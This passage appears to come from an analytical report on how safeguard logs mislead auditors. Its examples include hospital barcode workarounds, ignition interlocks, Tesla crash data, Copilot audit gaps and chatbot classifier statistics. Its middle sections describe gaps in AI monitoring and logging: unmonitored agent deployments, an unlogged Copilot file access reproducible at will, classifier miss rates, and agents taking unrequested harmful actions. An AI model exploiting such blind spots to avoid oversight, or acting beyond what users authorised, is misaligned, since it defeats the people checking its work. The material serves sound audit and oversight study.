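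A study of hospital barcode systems for giving medication identified 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes. Some nurses printed extra copies of patients' wristband barcodes, fixed them to carts, doorjambs, supply cupboards or their own belts, and scanned those instead. The system then records a successful match between patient and drug even if the nurse is standing next to a different patient. Other nurses scanned one package several times instead of scanning each package in the dose. If one of the unscanned packages held a different drug or strength, the log would still show the correct drug and strength.

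The study lists how the researchers learned of each workaround. The hospital logs were a source for only 3 of the 15 types. The researchers learned of the other 12, including the copied wristbands, by watching people, talking to them or analysing the process with them. An auditor who had only the logs would have missed most of the ways nurses got around the check.

The causes were mostly practical. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, batteries died, and some of the computer carts didn't fit through the door of the room. Few of these nurses had bad intentions, unlike a driver who wants to drive drunk, so a better wristband may do more than a stricter rule. But a false pass misleads an auditor just as much when the user meant well.

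Later researchers also used evidence from outside the logs. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* used data from four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016, where observers recorded workarounds while disguising the purpose of their visit. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of qualitative studies, found that a poor fit between the technology and clinical work can easily undo the benefits of scanning.

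When a user gets a harmful prompt past a chatbot's content safeguards, the company logs it as an ordinary request, or doesn't log it at all if it records only blocked prompts.

### Permitted overrides

A *permitted override* is a step that the designers provided for continuing when the safeguard objects or cannot do its check. Using one is not a bypass in the sense that matters to an audit. In the barcode systems, for example, a nurse who cannot scan a wristband because the patient is under sterile drapes can give the drug anyway and enter the reason. The log then correctly shows that the check did not take place.

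Koppel and colleagues counted these overrides in the logs for December 2005. Nurses overrode the medication check in 31,772 of 307,698 administrations (10.3%) and the patient check in 6,035 of 142,203 instances (4.2%). In 24,620 of the medication overrides, more than three quarters, the nurse reported that the barcode would not scan but did not say whether the barcode, the scanner or something else was at fault.

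The 10.3% override rate may be higher or lower than the actual rate of bypass. It counts emergencies and broken scanners, where overriding was the right thing to do, but misses copied wristbands, because a nurse who scans a copy doesn't need to override anything. If managers pressed nurses to override less, some might tape up more copies, which would lower the override rate while making the check less reliable.

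An override can also itself be a bypass. Hospitals often require a second nurse to confirm a high-risk drug, and the researchers found that staff sometimes avoided this check by overriding the medication in the system. The log entry is correct, but someone has to look into the stated reason to tell whether the override was justified.

Permission matters when deciding whether someone did wrong, but a permitted bypass leaves the same gap in the log as an unpermitted one. In June 2025, 548 Washington drivers had exemptions that let them drive an employer's vehicle without an interlock during working hours. If one of them had driven drunk in that vehicle, no interlock would have recorded it.

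### Anomalies and detected tampering

Anomalies have innocent explanations often enough that someone has to investigate them. An interlock may lose power because a driver is tampering with it or because a mechanic is changing the car's battery. Washington therefore requires a signed affidavit to be sent to the interlock's manufacturer whenever a garage services the car. If the log shows a power loss and an affidavit covers that time, the servicing probably explains it. If there is no affidavit, the manufacturer has reason to investigate.

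The State Patrol investigates tampering, but its June 2025 compliance report gives only the number of drivers without a device, not the number who tampered with one. Even a published count of tampering would be a minimum, because it would include a case only if the device sensed and recorded the tampering, the vendor recognised it in the download and reported it, and an officer confirmed it.

The last step depends heavily on staffing. The patrol's interlock unit has a sergeant and three troopers, and its routine compliance work focuses on violations that manufacturers report. The patrol told JLARC that it had paused this work during the outreach in Snohomish County because it didn't have enough people to do both. A graph of confirmed tampering cases could therefore dip in the spring of 2025 even if tampering had not declined.

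Mayer reports a drop in circumvention attempts after the first few weeks. Most drivers may have given up, but some may have discovered which methods the device doesn't record.

Collecting reports that don't depend on the device is a partial remedy. The Washington State Patrol asks the public to report anyone who drives without a required interlock or gets someone else to blow into it. A relative who reports the driver can expose a false pass that looks genuine in the log, but most such trips will have no witness willing to report them.

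### Logs full of approvals

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe and a careful reviewer would approve those too. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands. However, users can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

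Better evidence comes from an experiment the company commissioned. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the agent for a coding task, and partway through each session one prompt was replaced with the text of a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% among people who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

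The testers were working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than people working on their own projects, who may be more careful. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more attentive than usual. Anthropic had an interest in the result too, because it was about to replace most of the prompts with an automatic check, which the same post reports blocked 89% of the same commands. Even if ordinary users caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, most of those commands would still get through.

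The log cannot settle whether a user read the prompts. Suppose two users each answer 1,000 prompts, ten of which propose dangerous commands. One user reads every prompt and rejects the ten dangerous commands, along with 20 others that she doesn't want. The other hardly reads them and rejects 30, only one of which is dangerous. Both logs show 970 approvals and 30 rejections. If the log includes times, an auditor may notice that the second user approved 40 commands in a minute, which is an anomaly. But a long pause before an approval is weak evidence of reading, since the user may have been doing something else.

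When a user approves an action without reading the request, the log records a false pass, because it shows a review that didn't happen. Anthropic's production data probably contains examples. The company used a model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Of the sessions that went through manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automatic check. The 6.3% figure is far above the rate for ordinary use because it covers only flagged sessions.

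### Sessions without prompts

The 97% also covers only the prompts that users saw. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that turns off permission prompts. About 62% of users have used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some of these commands without a prompt, and many of the rules allowed practically anything.

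These are all settings the product offers, so using them is a permitted override, not a bypass. They still lower the prompts' coverage. If a dangerous command runs in a session without prompts, the approval log has no entry for it, and the approval rate for the remaining sessions stays at 97%.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, a session without manual approvals may still have been supervised. An interruption is probably better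 evidence of attention than an approval, because users usually have to notice something before they interrupt.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. It found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, so users could neither approve nor deny what the agent did there. An approval log for that browser would be empty however the agent behaved.

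A company that uses these agents can at least find out when the prompts were off, if it keeps the right records. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that organisations can export permission decisions and mode changes as log events, each tagged with the instruction that led to it. An auditor could use these events to separate sessions in which someone approved each action from those in which nobody had the chance to.

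The automatic classifier that replaces the prompts doesn't check every action, according to Anthropic's engineering post. File reads, edits inside the project folder and commands covered by a user's narrower rules go ahead without it. In the company's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

In the later post, Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include a denial by the classifier, and calls this evidence that the check is doing real work. False alarms alone could produce this figure, just as they could produce Fulkerson's share of drivers locked out at least once. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and the errors are independent, a session with 26 such actions has about a 10% chance of at least one denial. The classifier may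 well have stopped dangerous actions at Gusto, but the 10% doesn't establish that it did. The experiment with the 1,053 testers is much stronger evidence for the classifier.

### How much agent traffic developers monitor

Developers can also monitor what agents do without asking the user anything. OpenAI has a model review the work of the coding agents that its own staff use. IT Brief Australia reported that the company had run this system for five months and monitored tens of millions of trajectories, the sequences of steps that agents take on tasks. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and none triggered an alert of the highest severity. OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately, along with others they had not reported.

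OpenAI also published a figure for coverage, which few developers do. According to AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*, less than 0.1% of agent activity falls outside the monitoring, mostly in custom or local deployments. An auditor can use that figure to begin examining what the 1,000 alerts leave out. If the monitored total was 20 million trajectories, up to about 20,000 more may have run unmonitored.

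The figure depends on OpenAI knowing how much activity happens outside the monitor. The company can count an unmonitored agent only if it has some other record of it, so an agent that an employee set up on a separate machine without telling anyone might be missing from both numbers.

A share of traffic also differs from coverage, which is a share of *opportunities*. The two are equal only if agents misbehave as often in unmonitored deployments as in monitored ones. The rate may well be different in custom deployments, since they may lack other standard controls and anyone who wanted to avoid the monitor would use a custom deployment. Suppose agents misbehave in 1,000 of the 20 million monitored trajectories and 1,000 of the 20,000 unmonitored ones. The monitor then runs on 99.9% of the traffic but only half of the trajectories with misbehaviour.

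## Wrong entries and missing entries

A log can mislead an auditor even when nobody has bypassed the safeguard. An entry may be false (a *misrecording*) or absent (a *missing record*). Auditors can correct the total for misrecordings if they know how often entries are wrong. If they know only that entries are missing, they can calculate a range that must contain the true figure, but they need other evidence to tell where in that range it falls.

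### How breath tests become violations

An interlock records breath readings, but the agencies that supervise drivers mostly work with *violations*, which are events or combinations of events that a state has decided to act on. Taylor and colleagues found 10 to 12 vendors selling interlocks in the United States, whose reports used different formats and definitions. A single vendor might maintain more than 30 formats to satisfy different courts and agencies. One major provider said that the states had at least five definitions of a lockout, the most basic function of an interlock.

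Under some definitions, an innocent act counts as circumventing an ignition interlock. Colorado's definition includes failing to provide a retest, while New Mexico's covers only starting the car without a genuine test. Drivers often miss a retest because the device prompts them for one just as they arrive, and they switch off the engine without taking it. Colorado's definition counts this as circumvention.

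Vendors within one state can also differ in what they count as a violation. In a 2012 comparison of five vendors' devices, three counted a power interruption of more than five minutes as a violation, one did not, and the setting did not apply to the fifth. Carl's interlock lost power for 40 minutes in the earlier example, so whether he has a violation on his record could depend on which company installed it.

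The week of tests below is invented, but the rules are those Taylor and colleagues list for Florida and Illinois. Both states lock the car at a reading of 0.025 (Florida since July 2013). Florida counts a violation when a driver fails two start-up tests within four hours. Illinois counts one when a driver fails five within 24 hours or ten within 30 days. Both states also count a missed retest as a violation. Illinois also counts readings of 0.05 or more, but the driver in this example has none.

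| What the interlock recorded | Florida | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 7.00 and 7.20 a.m.: failed start-up tests at 0.034 and 0.030 | 1 | 0 |
| Wednesday, 11.00 and 11.15 p.m.: failed start-up tests at 0.045 and 0.044 | 1 | 0 |
| Friday, 7.10 a.m.: failed start-up test at 0.027 | 0 | 0 |
| Saturday, 1.00 and 1.30 a.m.: failed start-up tests at 0.048 and 0.046 | 1 | 0 |
| Sunday, 4.00 p.m.: missed retest | 1 | 1 |
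| **Violations** | **4** | **1** |

If the driver has fewer than three other failures in the surrounding 30 days, the same week counts as four violations in Florida and one in Illinois. The difference matters to the driver because a third violation in Florida brings a referral to treatment and a longer interlock period, according to *Ignition Interlock Device Program* (2019), an audit by the state's motor vehicle department (FLHSMV).

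Florida's rule isn't always stricter than Illinois's. A driver who fails one start-up test on each of ten days in a month has no violation in Florida but one in Illinois, so an auditor can't convert one state's count into the other's by multiplying by a fixed number.

Each count is correct under its own state's rules, but adding them together or ranking the states by them is a mistake. An auditor can avoid it by applying one rule to all the readings, but only with the readings themselves, not just the violations.

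### Who filters the data

Many states never receive the readings. In 2012, Illinois and Maryland took all the data from the vendors and applied their own rules. Arizona and Florida gave the vendors a list of violation codes to report. Colorado, North Carolina, Washington and New Mexico relied on the vendors to pick out the violations. Some vendors did this at their national headquarters, while others left it to regional offices or to the staff of each service centre. One vendor reported that some jurisdictions asked not to receive any reports.

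Filtering can improve a log. North Carolina's vendor flagged failed start-ups that looked like false alarms, typically a positive reading from alcohol in the mouth followed by a lower or zero reading. Filtering also saves money. North Carolina needed only one dedicated employee to monitor the reports. But a state that sees only the filtered reports can't easily tell if the vendor's filter is wrong.

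Taylor and colleagues also saw a conflict of interest. Vendors collect a monthly fee for as long as the interlock stays in the car, and in many states violations extend that time, so a vendor can earn more by reporting more of them. Vendors also have a commercial reason to report fewer, because a vendor known for less intensive monitoring may attract more customers. A reader can't tell from a violation count whether either motive affected it.

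One vendor told the researchers that honest screening was in its interest because its contracts depended on it. That argument is good where a state checks the filtering against the raw data, but weak where the state never sees that data. An AI company that publishes a count of blocked requests is in a similar position to the vendor, because it runs the safeguard, decides what counts as a block and benefits from how the total looks.

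Sometimes a log is wrong because the device is faulty. Oklahoma put interlocks from six companies into state vehicles, and testers deliberately committed a list of violations and compared it with each device's log. All six devices had to meet the same configuration requirements, so the logs should have matched. None passed the whole test. The faults included failing to record bypasses and refused retests, and resetting violations incorrectly. Five vendors eventually passed and received certification. An official reading those logs without a list of the actual violations would have had little reason to suspect them.

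### A classifier's label stored as a fact

If an interlock stores a reading of 0.034, someone can apply a different rule to it years later. A classifier also produces a number, a score for how likely a message is to be harmful, which the system compares with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.70, a message that scores 0.71 gets the label "self-harm" and one that scores 0.69 doesn't. If the log keeps only the label, the message that scored 0.71 looks the same as one that scored 0.99.

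The label is an estimate, but people can easily forget this as the label moves from the log to a dashboard and then to a published report or court filing. The count of 377 self-harm messages in the Raine case is made up of such estimates.

The mistake can also spread to later classifiers. Testing a new classifier against the old one's labels measures how often the two agree, so if the new one correctly flags a message the old one missed, the test counts that as an error. To measure either classifier's error rates, a company needs people to label a sample of conversations without relying on the stored labels.

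### Correcting for imperfect detection

With those error rates, an auditor can estimate how many dangerous conversations there really were. *Sensitivity* is another name for the detection rate, and *specificity* is the share of harmless conversations that the classifier leaves unflagged. If p is the true share of conversations that are dangerous, then

flagged rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

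The first product is the correct flags and the second is the false alarms. Solving for p gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

Suppose a classifier flags 5,000 of a chatbot's 1,000,000 conversations, a rate of 0.005, and has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.998. The true rate of dangerous conversations is (0.005 + 0.998 − 1) ÷ (0.6 + 0.998 − 1) = 0.003 ÷ 0.598, or about 0.005017, which is about 5,017 conversations. The classifier flagged 60% of them, about 3,010, and the other 1,990 flags were false alarms.

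The estimate of 5,017 is close to the raw count of 5,000 only because the classifier's two kinds of error happen to nearly cancel. It missed about 2,007 dangerous conversations and wrongly flagged 1,990 harmless ones. A company that published the raw count would report nearly the right total, even though about two in five of its flags were wrong.

### Why the estimate is unstable when harm is rare

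The answer depends heavily on the specificity. Here is the same calculation for slightly different specificities, still with 5,000 flags and a sensitivity of 0.6.

| Specificity | False alarms | Correct flags | Estimated dangerous conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 993 | 4,007 | 6,678 |
| 0.998 | 1,990 | 3,010 | 5,017 |
| 0.997 | 2,990 | 2,010 | 3,350 |
| 0.996 | 3,993 | 1,007 | 1,678 |
| 0.995 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

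Lowering the specificity by 0.3 percentage points reduces the estimate from 5,017 to zero. The formula gives a negative number when specificity is below 0.995, which means at least one input must be wrong.

This happens because harmless conversations outnumber dangerous ones by about 200 to 1. Changing the specificity by a tenth of a percentage point adds or removes about 1,000 false alarms, and there are only 5,000 flags in total. If 200,000 of the million conversations were dangerous, the same classifier would produce 121,600 flags, and assuming a specificity of 0.997 instead of 0.998 would change the estimate by less than 1%.

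Measuring specificity that precisely takes a lot of labelling. Suppose reviewers label 10,000 harmless conversations and find that the classifier wrongly flagged 20 of them. The measured specificity is 0.998, but because of chance, the true rate of false alarms could reasonably be anywhere from about 12 to 31 per 10,000. The estimated number of dangerous conversations would then range from about 3,200 to 6,300. With only 1,000 labelled conversations and two false alarms, it would range from zero to about 8,000.

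Reviewers can estimate the number of correct flags without knowing the specificity by reading a random sample of the flags. If they read 500 and find about 300 correct, the estimate is accurate to within about 7%. They still need the sensitivity to estimate how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed, and that is hard to measure because a random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain only about 50 dangerous ones.

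Bypass also affects the estimate, because users who disguise what they want lower the safeguard's sensitivity. A company might measure a sensitivity of 0.6 on plainly worded test messages when the figure in live use is only 0.3. Using the lower figure, the estimate from the same log would double to about 10,067 dangerous conversations.

### Thresholds and versions that change without a mark

The correction works only if the auditor uses the error rates of the classifier that produced the flags. Suppose the company lowers its threshold at the end of the month, which raises the sensitivity to 0.7 and reduces the specificity to 0.996. The next month again has 5,017 dangerous conversations in a million. The classifier now flags about 3,512 of them and about 3,980 harmless conversations, so the log contains 7,492 flags, 50% more than before.

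An auditor who doesn't know about the change and applies the old error rates will make the mistake worse by correcting the count, calculating about 9,184 dangerous conversations, an apparent rise of 83% even though nothing about the users has changed. A new version of the model can have the same effect as a new threshold, and may also move errors from one group of users to another. If each entry includes the score, the threshold and the model version, the auditor can at least split the log at the change and correct each part separately.

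### Installations that nobody can confirm

Missing records are harder to deal with because an absent entry often has two possible meanings. Casanova Powell Consulting and Smith (2023) encountered this problem in *Impact of Compliance-Based Removal Laws on Alcohol-Impaired Driving Recidivism*, a study of laws that let drivers have an interlock removed only after a set period without violations. They compared Tennessee and Washington, which had such a law, with Arkansas and Iowa, which did not, using records of arrests, convictions and installations from 2016 to 2019.

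Only about a third of the offenders had a valid installation in the records. For the rest, the researchers could not tell whether the driver had never installed an interlock or the state had lost or never received the record. From these data alone, the share of offenders with an interlock could be anywhere from about a third to all of them, though other evidence, such as the Washington licensing audit, makes it very unlikely that everyone complied.

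The uncertainty also affects the study's main result. Among drivers with a recorded installation, 1.7% in Tennessee and 3.7% in Washington reoffended after installation, compared with 5.6% in Arkansas and 6.0% in Iowa. The researchers called this a correlation and a promising first sign that the laws reduce reoffending. But the comparison leaves out most offenders, and the four states may be missing different kinds of records. If Iowa's officials were more likely to complete a driver's file after a second arrest, for example, reoffenders would be over-represented among its recorded installations.

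The researchers chose the study's four states because they could supply reliable data on time, so data from other states may be worse. When the researchers also counted extensions of the interlock period as a sign of reoffending, the results ranged from 11.5% in Tennessee to 63.1% in Washington. They put less weight on this measure because the data on how long drivers had the device were relatively poor. The Governors Highway Safety Association commissioned the study, and an interlock vendor paid for it.

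Florida's auditors could compare the installation records with vendors' payments, because vendors owe the state $12 for each interlock they install. Vendors reported 12,369 installations in the 2017–18 financial year but paid $147,072, which is the fee for 12,256. FLHSMV considered the overall gap of about 1% immaterial but found significant differences for individual vendors. Vendors had paid twice for some installations and not at all for others, so the errors partly cancelled out in the total, as the missed conversations and false alarms did in the earlier example.

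The same audit found missing records of a simpler kind. For the first seven months of 2018, each of Florida's five vendors had failed to submit at least one of four required reports. The department had no system for tracking whether reports arrived, so it could not easily distinguish a vendor with nothing to report from one that had not reported. (What officials do with the reports they receive is a separate matter.)

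### Gaps in Tesla's crash data

Cars that send data automatically should avoid some of these problems, since nobody has to remember to file a report. Tesla's cars do this over a cellular connection. The company's Autopilot system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, and the car is supposed to warn drivers who stop paying attention. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports the findings of an investigation into Autopilot crashes, including what is missing from Tesla's data.

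Tesla receives crash data only if the car has a suitable connection and the crash doesn't damage the antenna. Even then, it receives data mainly for crashes that set off an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or a similar explosive device. NHTSA calculated that airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that American police report. It concluded that Tesla does not know about every crash involving Autopilot, or even every severe one, and it found some that Tesla had not learned about from the cars' data.

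If Tesla learned of only 18% of its police-reported crashes, 100 known crashes would mean a total of about 556. The real total could be well below 556, because the 18% covers all makes of car. NHTSA found that crashes in which neither Autopilot nor the driver reacted were often severe, so they may set off airbags more often. Even so, Tesla's crash count is too low, and a crash rate based on it will also be too low unless it covers only the kinds of crashes that Tesla reliably detects.

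Tesla typically publishes its rates as miles driven per crash with one of these deployments. Readers can fairly compare this measure with the same measure for other cars. Comparing it with a rate for all police-reported crashes would make Autopilot look much safer than it is.

Missing data can also make a careful company look bad. NHTSA found that most of the other manufacturers it questioned relied mainly on customer claims to learn of crashes. A manufacturer whose cars report crashes automatically may therefore have more crashes on record than one whose cars don't, even if its system is safer. NHTSA said it did not base its finding that Autopilot had a safety defect on a simple comparison of crash counts. It also examined how the crashes happened, including how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

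Tesla's Full Self-Driving system relies on cameras, and a separate function should detect when glare or dust has impaired them and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. A log of alerts would have no entries for the cases where the function failed to detect the problem, which were discovered through the crashes instead.

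Crash records are incomplete too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with the system engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. The warning may therefore have failed in more crashes than the nine incidents NHTSA could identify.

### Copilot's missing audit entries

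Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can read and summarise a company's documents. When Copilot opens a file for someone, Microsoft's audit log is supposed to record which file. Companies use this log to investigate leaks and to show regulators who had access to sensitive data.

In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents without the log showing that it had opened the file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* gives his account. Microsoft rated the fault "important" and told him that it would release a full fix on 17 August but had no plans to inform customers. Korman later learned that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had found and disclosed the problem a year earlier.

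Independent accounts are more specific about what was missing. Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) explains that the audit event lacked the file's name, and heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty log entry. An auditor who counted Copilot interactions might have found the expected number and overlooked the gap, but a search for everyone who had read a particular file could have missed some readers.

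Korman found the fault by accident while testing his own company's software, so it probably affected people who weren't trying to hide anything. Many customers' logs are therefore likely to be incomplete, though nobody outside Microsoft has the data to say how many.

Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a related gap in Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. When the researchers carried out administrative actions that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged events, four types of event were missing from the log, including changes to an agent's authentication and to its logging settings. Microsoft fixed all four after Datadog reported them in September 2025, but by November two had become unreliable again. In March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

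Missing entries are harder to notice when a log records a type of event only sometimes than when it never does. An auditor who finds a few entries for changed logging settings will reasonably assume that the log records all such changes. Missing entries of this type also conceal other gaps, because they would have explained why an agent's conversation records stop.

### Confidentiality rules that were on but did not work

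A setting can mislead in the same way as a log entry. Microsoft's customers can create a rule to stop Copilot from using emails labelled "Confidential". In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised confidential emails for some customers who had the rule switched on. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes the service advisory in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February. Underhill's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (2026) and TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* also report that Microsoft confirmed the bug.

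Here the safeguard failed to engage, so there was no block to log. In the earlier formula, the detection rate fell for two folders and stayed the same elsewhere. Someone checking the settings would have found the rule switched on, and someone checking for blocks could have found some from the other folders, so both would have had evidence that the rule was working. A specialist in this software wrote the Office365ITPros article, and he noticed that the fault had affected his own organisation only after a reader's comment drew his attention to it.

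### Why records are seldom missing at random

The simplest way to handle missing entries is to assume they resemble the rest. If a company has lost 10% of its log, it could estimate the full count by dividing the count it has by 0.9. This estimate is correct on average if the losses have nothing to do with what the entries contained, which statisticians call *missing completely at random*. A disk failure that erases every tenth entry would nearly meet this condition.

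Most of the losses described here are different, because the cause of the loss is related to what the missing record would have contained. A violent crash can destroy the antenna needed to report it, while a minor crash may never trigger a report. An interlock may lose power because someone is tampering with it. A vendor's filter removes particular kinds of entries by design. Korman also found that he could reproduce the Copilot gap at will, so anyone else who discovered it could have used it whenever they wanted to avoid leaving a record.

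Chatbot logs may have the same problem. If users can choose an unlogged mode, some will use it for the conversations they most want to hide. Others will use it for ordinary privacy, and a company may agree not to store the conversations of business customers, who might misuse the product less than the public does. The unlogged conversations could therefore be either more or less dangerous than the logged ones, and readers can't tell which from the log.

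### Worst-case bounds

An auditor who doesn't want to guess can calculate the lowest and highest rates that the missing records allow. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100,000 are unlogged, and the other 900,000 contain 4,500 true activations. The lowest possible rate assumes that the safeguard never engaged in an unlogged conversation:

4,500 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.45%

The highest assumes that it engaged in all of them:

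(4,500 + 100,000) ÷ 1,000,000 = 10.45%

The rate in the logged conversations is 0.5%, and the overall rate would also be 0.5% if the unlogged conversations were similar. Without that assumption, the log shows only that the overall rate is between 0.45% and 10.45%.

The bounds differ by the share of conversations that are missing, here 10 percentage points. Collecting another million conversations won't narrow the range if 10% of those are unlogged too. Even a small missing share matters when activations are rare. In the earlier example, OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 alerts from 20 million monitored trajectories, and another 20,000 trajectories were unmonitored. The share of all trajectories that would have triggered an alert is therefore between 0.005% and 0.105%, so the upper bound is 21 times the lower one.

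The bounds are more useful when the event is common. In 143 of the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA analysed in detail, the front of the car hit something in its path. The agency had enough data to measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of them, and in 59 of those (54%) it had been visible for at least five seconds. If the hazard was visible for less than five seconds in all 34 remaining crashes, the share falls to 41%. If it was visible for at least five seconds in all of them, the share rises to 65%. Either way, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see the hazard in a large share of these crashes.

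It is implausible that all 100,000 unlogged conversations in the chatbot example were dangerous, so an auditor can narrow the range by defending a lower limit. If there is good evidence that activations are at most five times as common in unlogged conversations as in logged ones, the unlogged conversations contain no more than 2,500 activations, and the overall rate is between 0.45% and 0.70%. That evidence must come from outside the log, for example from a study in which some users of the unlogged mode agree to let researchers read their conversations.

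All of these calculations require the number of missing records. A chatbot company may know this number, because its servers can count conversations without storing them. Copilot's customers don't know how many records are missing from the audit log. A company whose log shows that Copilot opened 1,000 files in July 2025 can be fairly sure that Copilot opened at least that many, but has no basis for setting an upper limit.

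## When a recorded activation changes nothing

Even a complete and accurate log would show only that the safeguard activated. An auditor needs separate evidence that someone responded, and more evidence that the response reduced harm. An ignition interlock log may correctly show that a driver failed a breath test, but not whether a probation officer read the entry or whether the driver then called a taxi or borrowed a car.

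Failing to respond to an activation matters more for some safeguards than for others. A lockout keeps the car parked even if nobody reads the log, so a failure to respond affects only what the driver does later. A flag on a chatbot conversation doesn't change the replies the user gets until a person or another piece of software acts on it.

### Failed breath tests that courts never heard about

In New York, county officials monitor people whom a court has ordered to use an interlock and must report failed tests and suspected tampering to the court and the district attorney. The New York State Comptroller audited how six counties did this between January 2010 and May 2015. The auditors reviewed 215 cases with an installed interlock and found failed tests or suspected tampering in 70. In 55 of those 70 (79%), officials reported the activity late or not at all.

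According to the New York State Comptroller, officials in two counties did not report people who had tried several times to start a car with alcohol readings between 0.051 and 0.151. Even the lowest of these readings was more than twice 0.025, the level above which the state's interlocks lock the car.

The officials did even worse with another 66 people, who had left no log. These people owned or drove a vehicle but installed the interlock late or never. The officials failed to report 50 of them and reported 14 late.

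The counties generally worked with drivers to help them comply, so some of the unreported drivers may have received a warning or a phone call. The audit shows that courts and prosecutors did not hear about most of these cases in time, but it does not show that nobody responded. It also covers only six counties, so its findings may not hold for the rest of the state.

State auditors in Maryland found a similar problem in 2010 at the agency that supervises people on probation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Md. parole officers fail to report drunken drivers’ probation violations*, one driver with three drunk-driving convictions violated his probation 14 times in six months by trying to drive after drinking. His ignition interlock stopped him and logged his alcohol level each time, but the agency reported none of the violations to the court.

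The 14 violations all come from one man, so they don't show how common the problem was. In a test of 21 cases, the auditors also found five other offenders with repeated unreported violations. Even if the auditors drew those cases at random, five out of 21 is consistent with a true rate from about 8% to 47%. The agency replied that state law didn't make clear which violations it had to report.

Some apparent failures to respond occurred because officers never received the report. Poinski, in *Parole and Probation Division doesn’t keep track of DUI interlock program*, reports that 78 of the 196 monthly interlock reports that should have been on file were missing. The auditors had found the same problem in 2007.

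A separate audit of Maryland's Motor Vehicle Administration (MVA), which ran the programme jointly, found that employees could also cancel a response after it was due. Drivers were supposed to lose their licences after failing three breath tests, but employees had manually overridden some of the failures without paperwork to justify it. Those drivers would have kept their licences even if the interlock logs had been perfect.

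### Closer monitoring in Maryland

A randomised trial in the same state found that drivers complied better when staff monitored their interlock logs more closely. *The Effects of Closer Monitoring on Driver Compliance with Interlock Restrictions* (Zador, Ahlin and colleagues, 2011) covers 2,168 people with multiple drunk-driving offences in the state's interlock programme. Research staff closely monitored one group, while the MVA monitored the other in its usual way. The researchers then compared how often each group's logs showed failed start-up tests, failed or refused retests, and disconnections of the device, all per 1,000 engine starts.

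The trial assigned drivers to closer monitoring at random, so more careful drivers ending up in that group can't explain the result. But the MVA's usual monitoring may have been as lax during the trial as the auditors later found it. If so, the trial compared close monitoring with very little, and a state that already reads its logs might gain less.

The outcome also comes from the interlock's own log, so, as in Alberta, some of the improvement could come from drivers who switched to another car after drinking. Random assignment doesn't remove this possibility, because closer monitoring could itself lead drivers to switch cars.

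Traffic offences are a better measure of harm, since police can catch a drunk driver in any car. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention programmes, summarises two Maryland studies that compared interlock users with a control group. In one, 5.9% of the interlock group and 9.1% of the control group committed an alcohol-related traffic violation within two years. In the other, the interlock group had 32% fewer violations over four years. These results support the claim that interlocks reduce drunk driving, but because the studies only compared drivers with and without the device, they can't show how much of the benefit depends on somebody reading the log.

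Lockouts alone may not change people much. Voas writes that in all but one of the evaluations, the reduction in reoffending ended when the interlock came off. If the device mostly restrains drivers while it is in the car, any lasting change has to come from what courts, agencies and counsellors do with the information it records.

### Truck drivers who kept to their hours and drove faster

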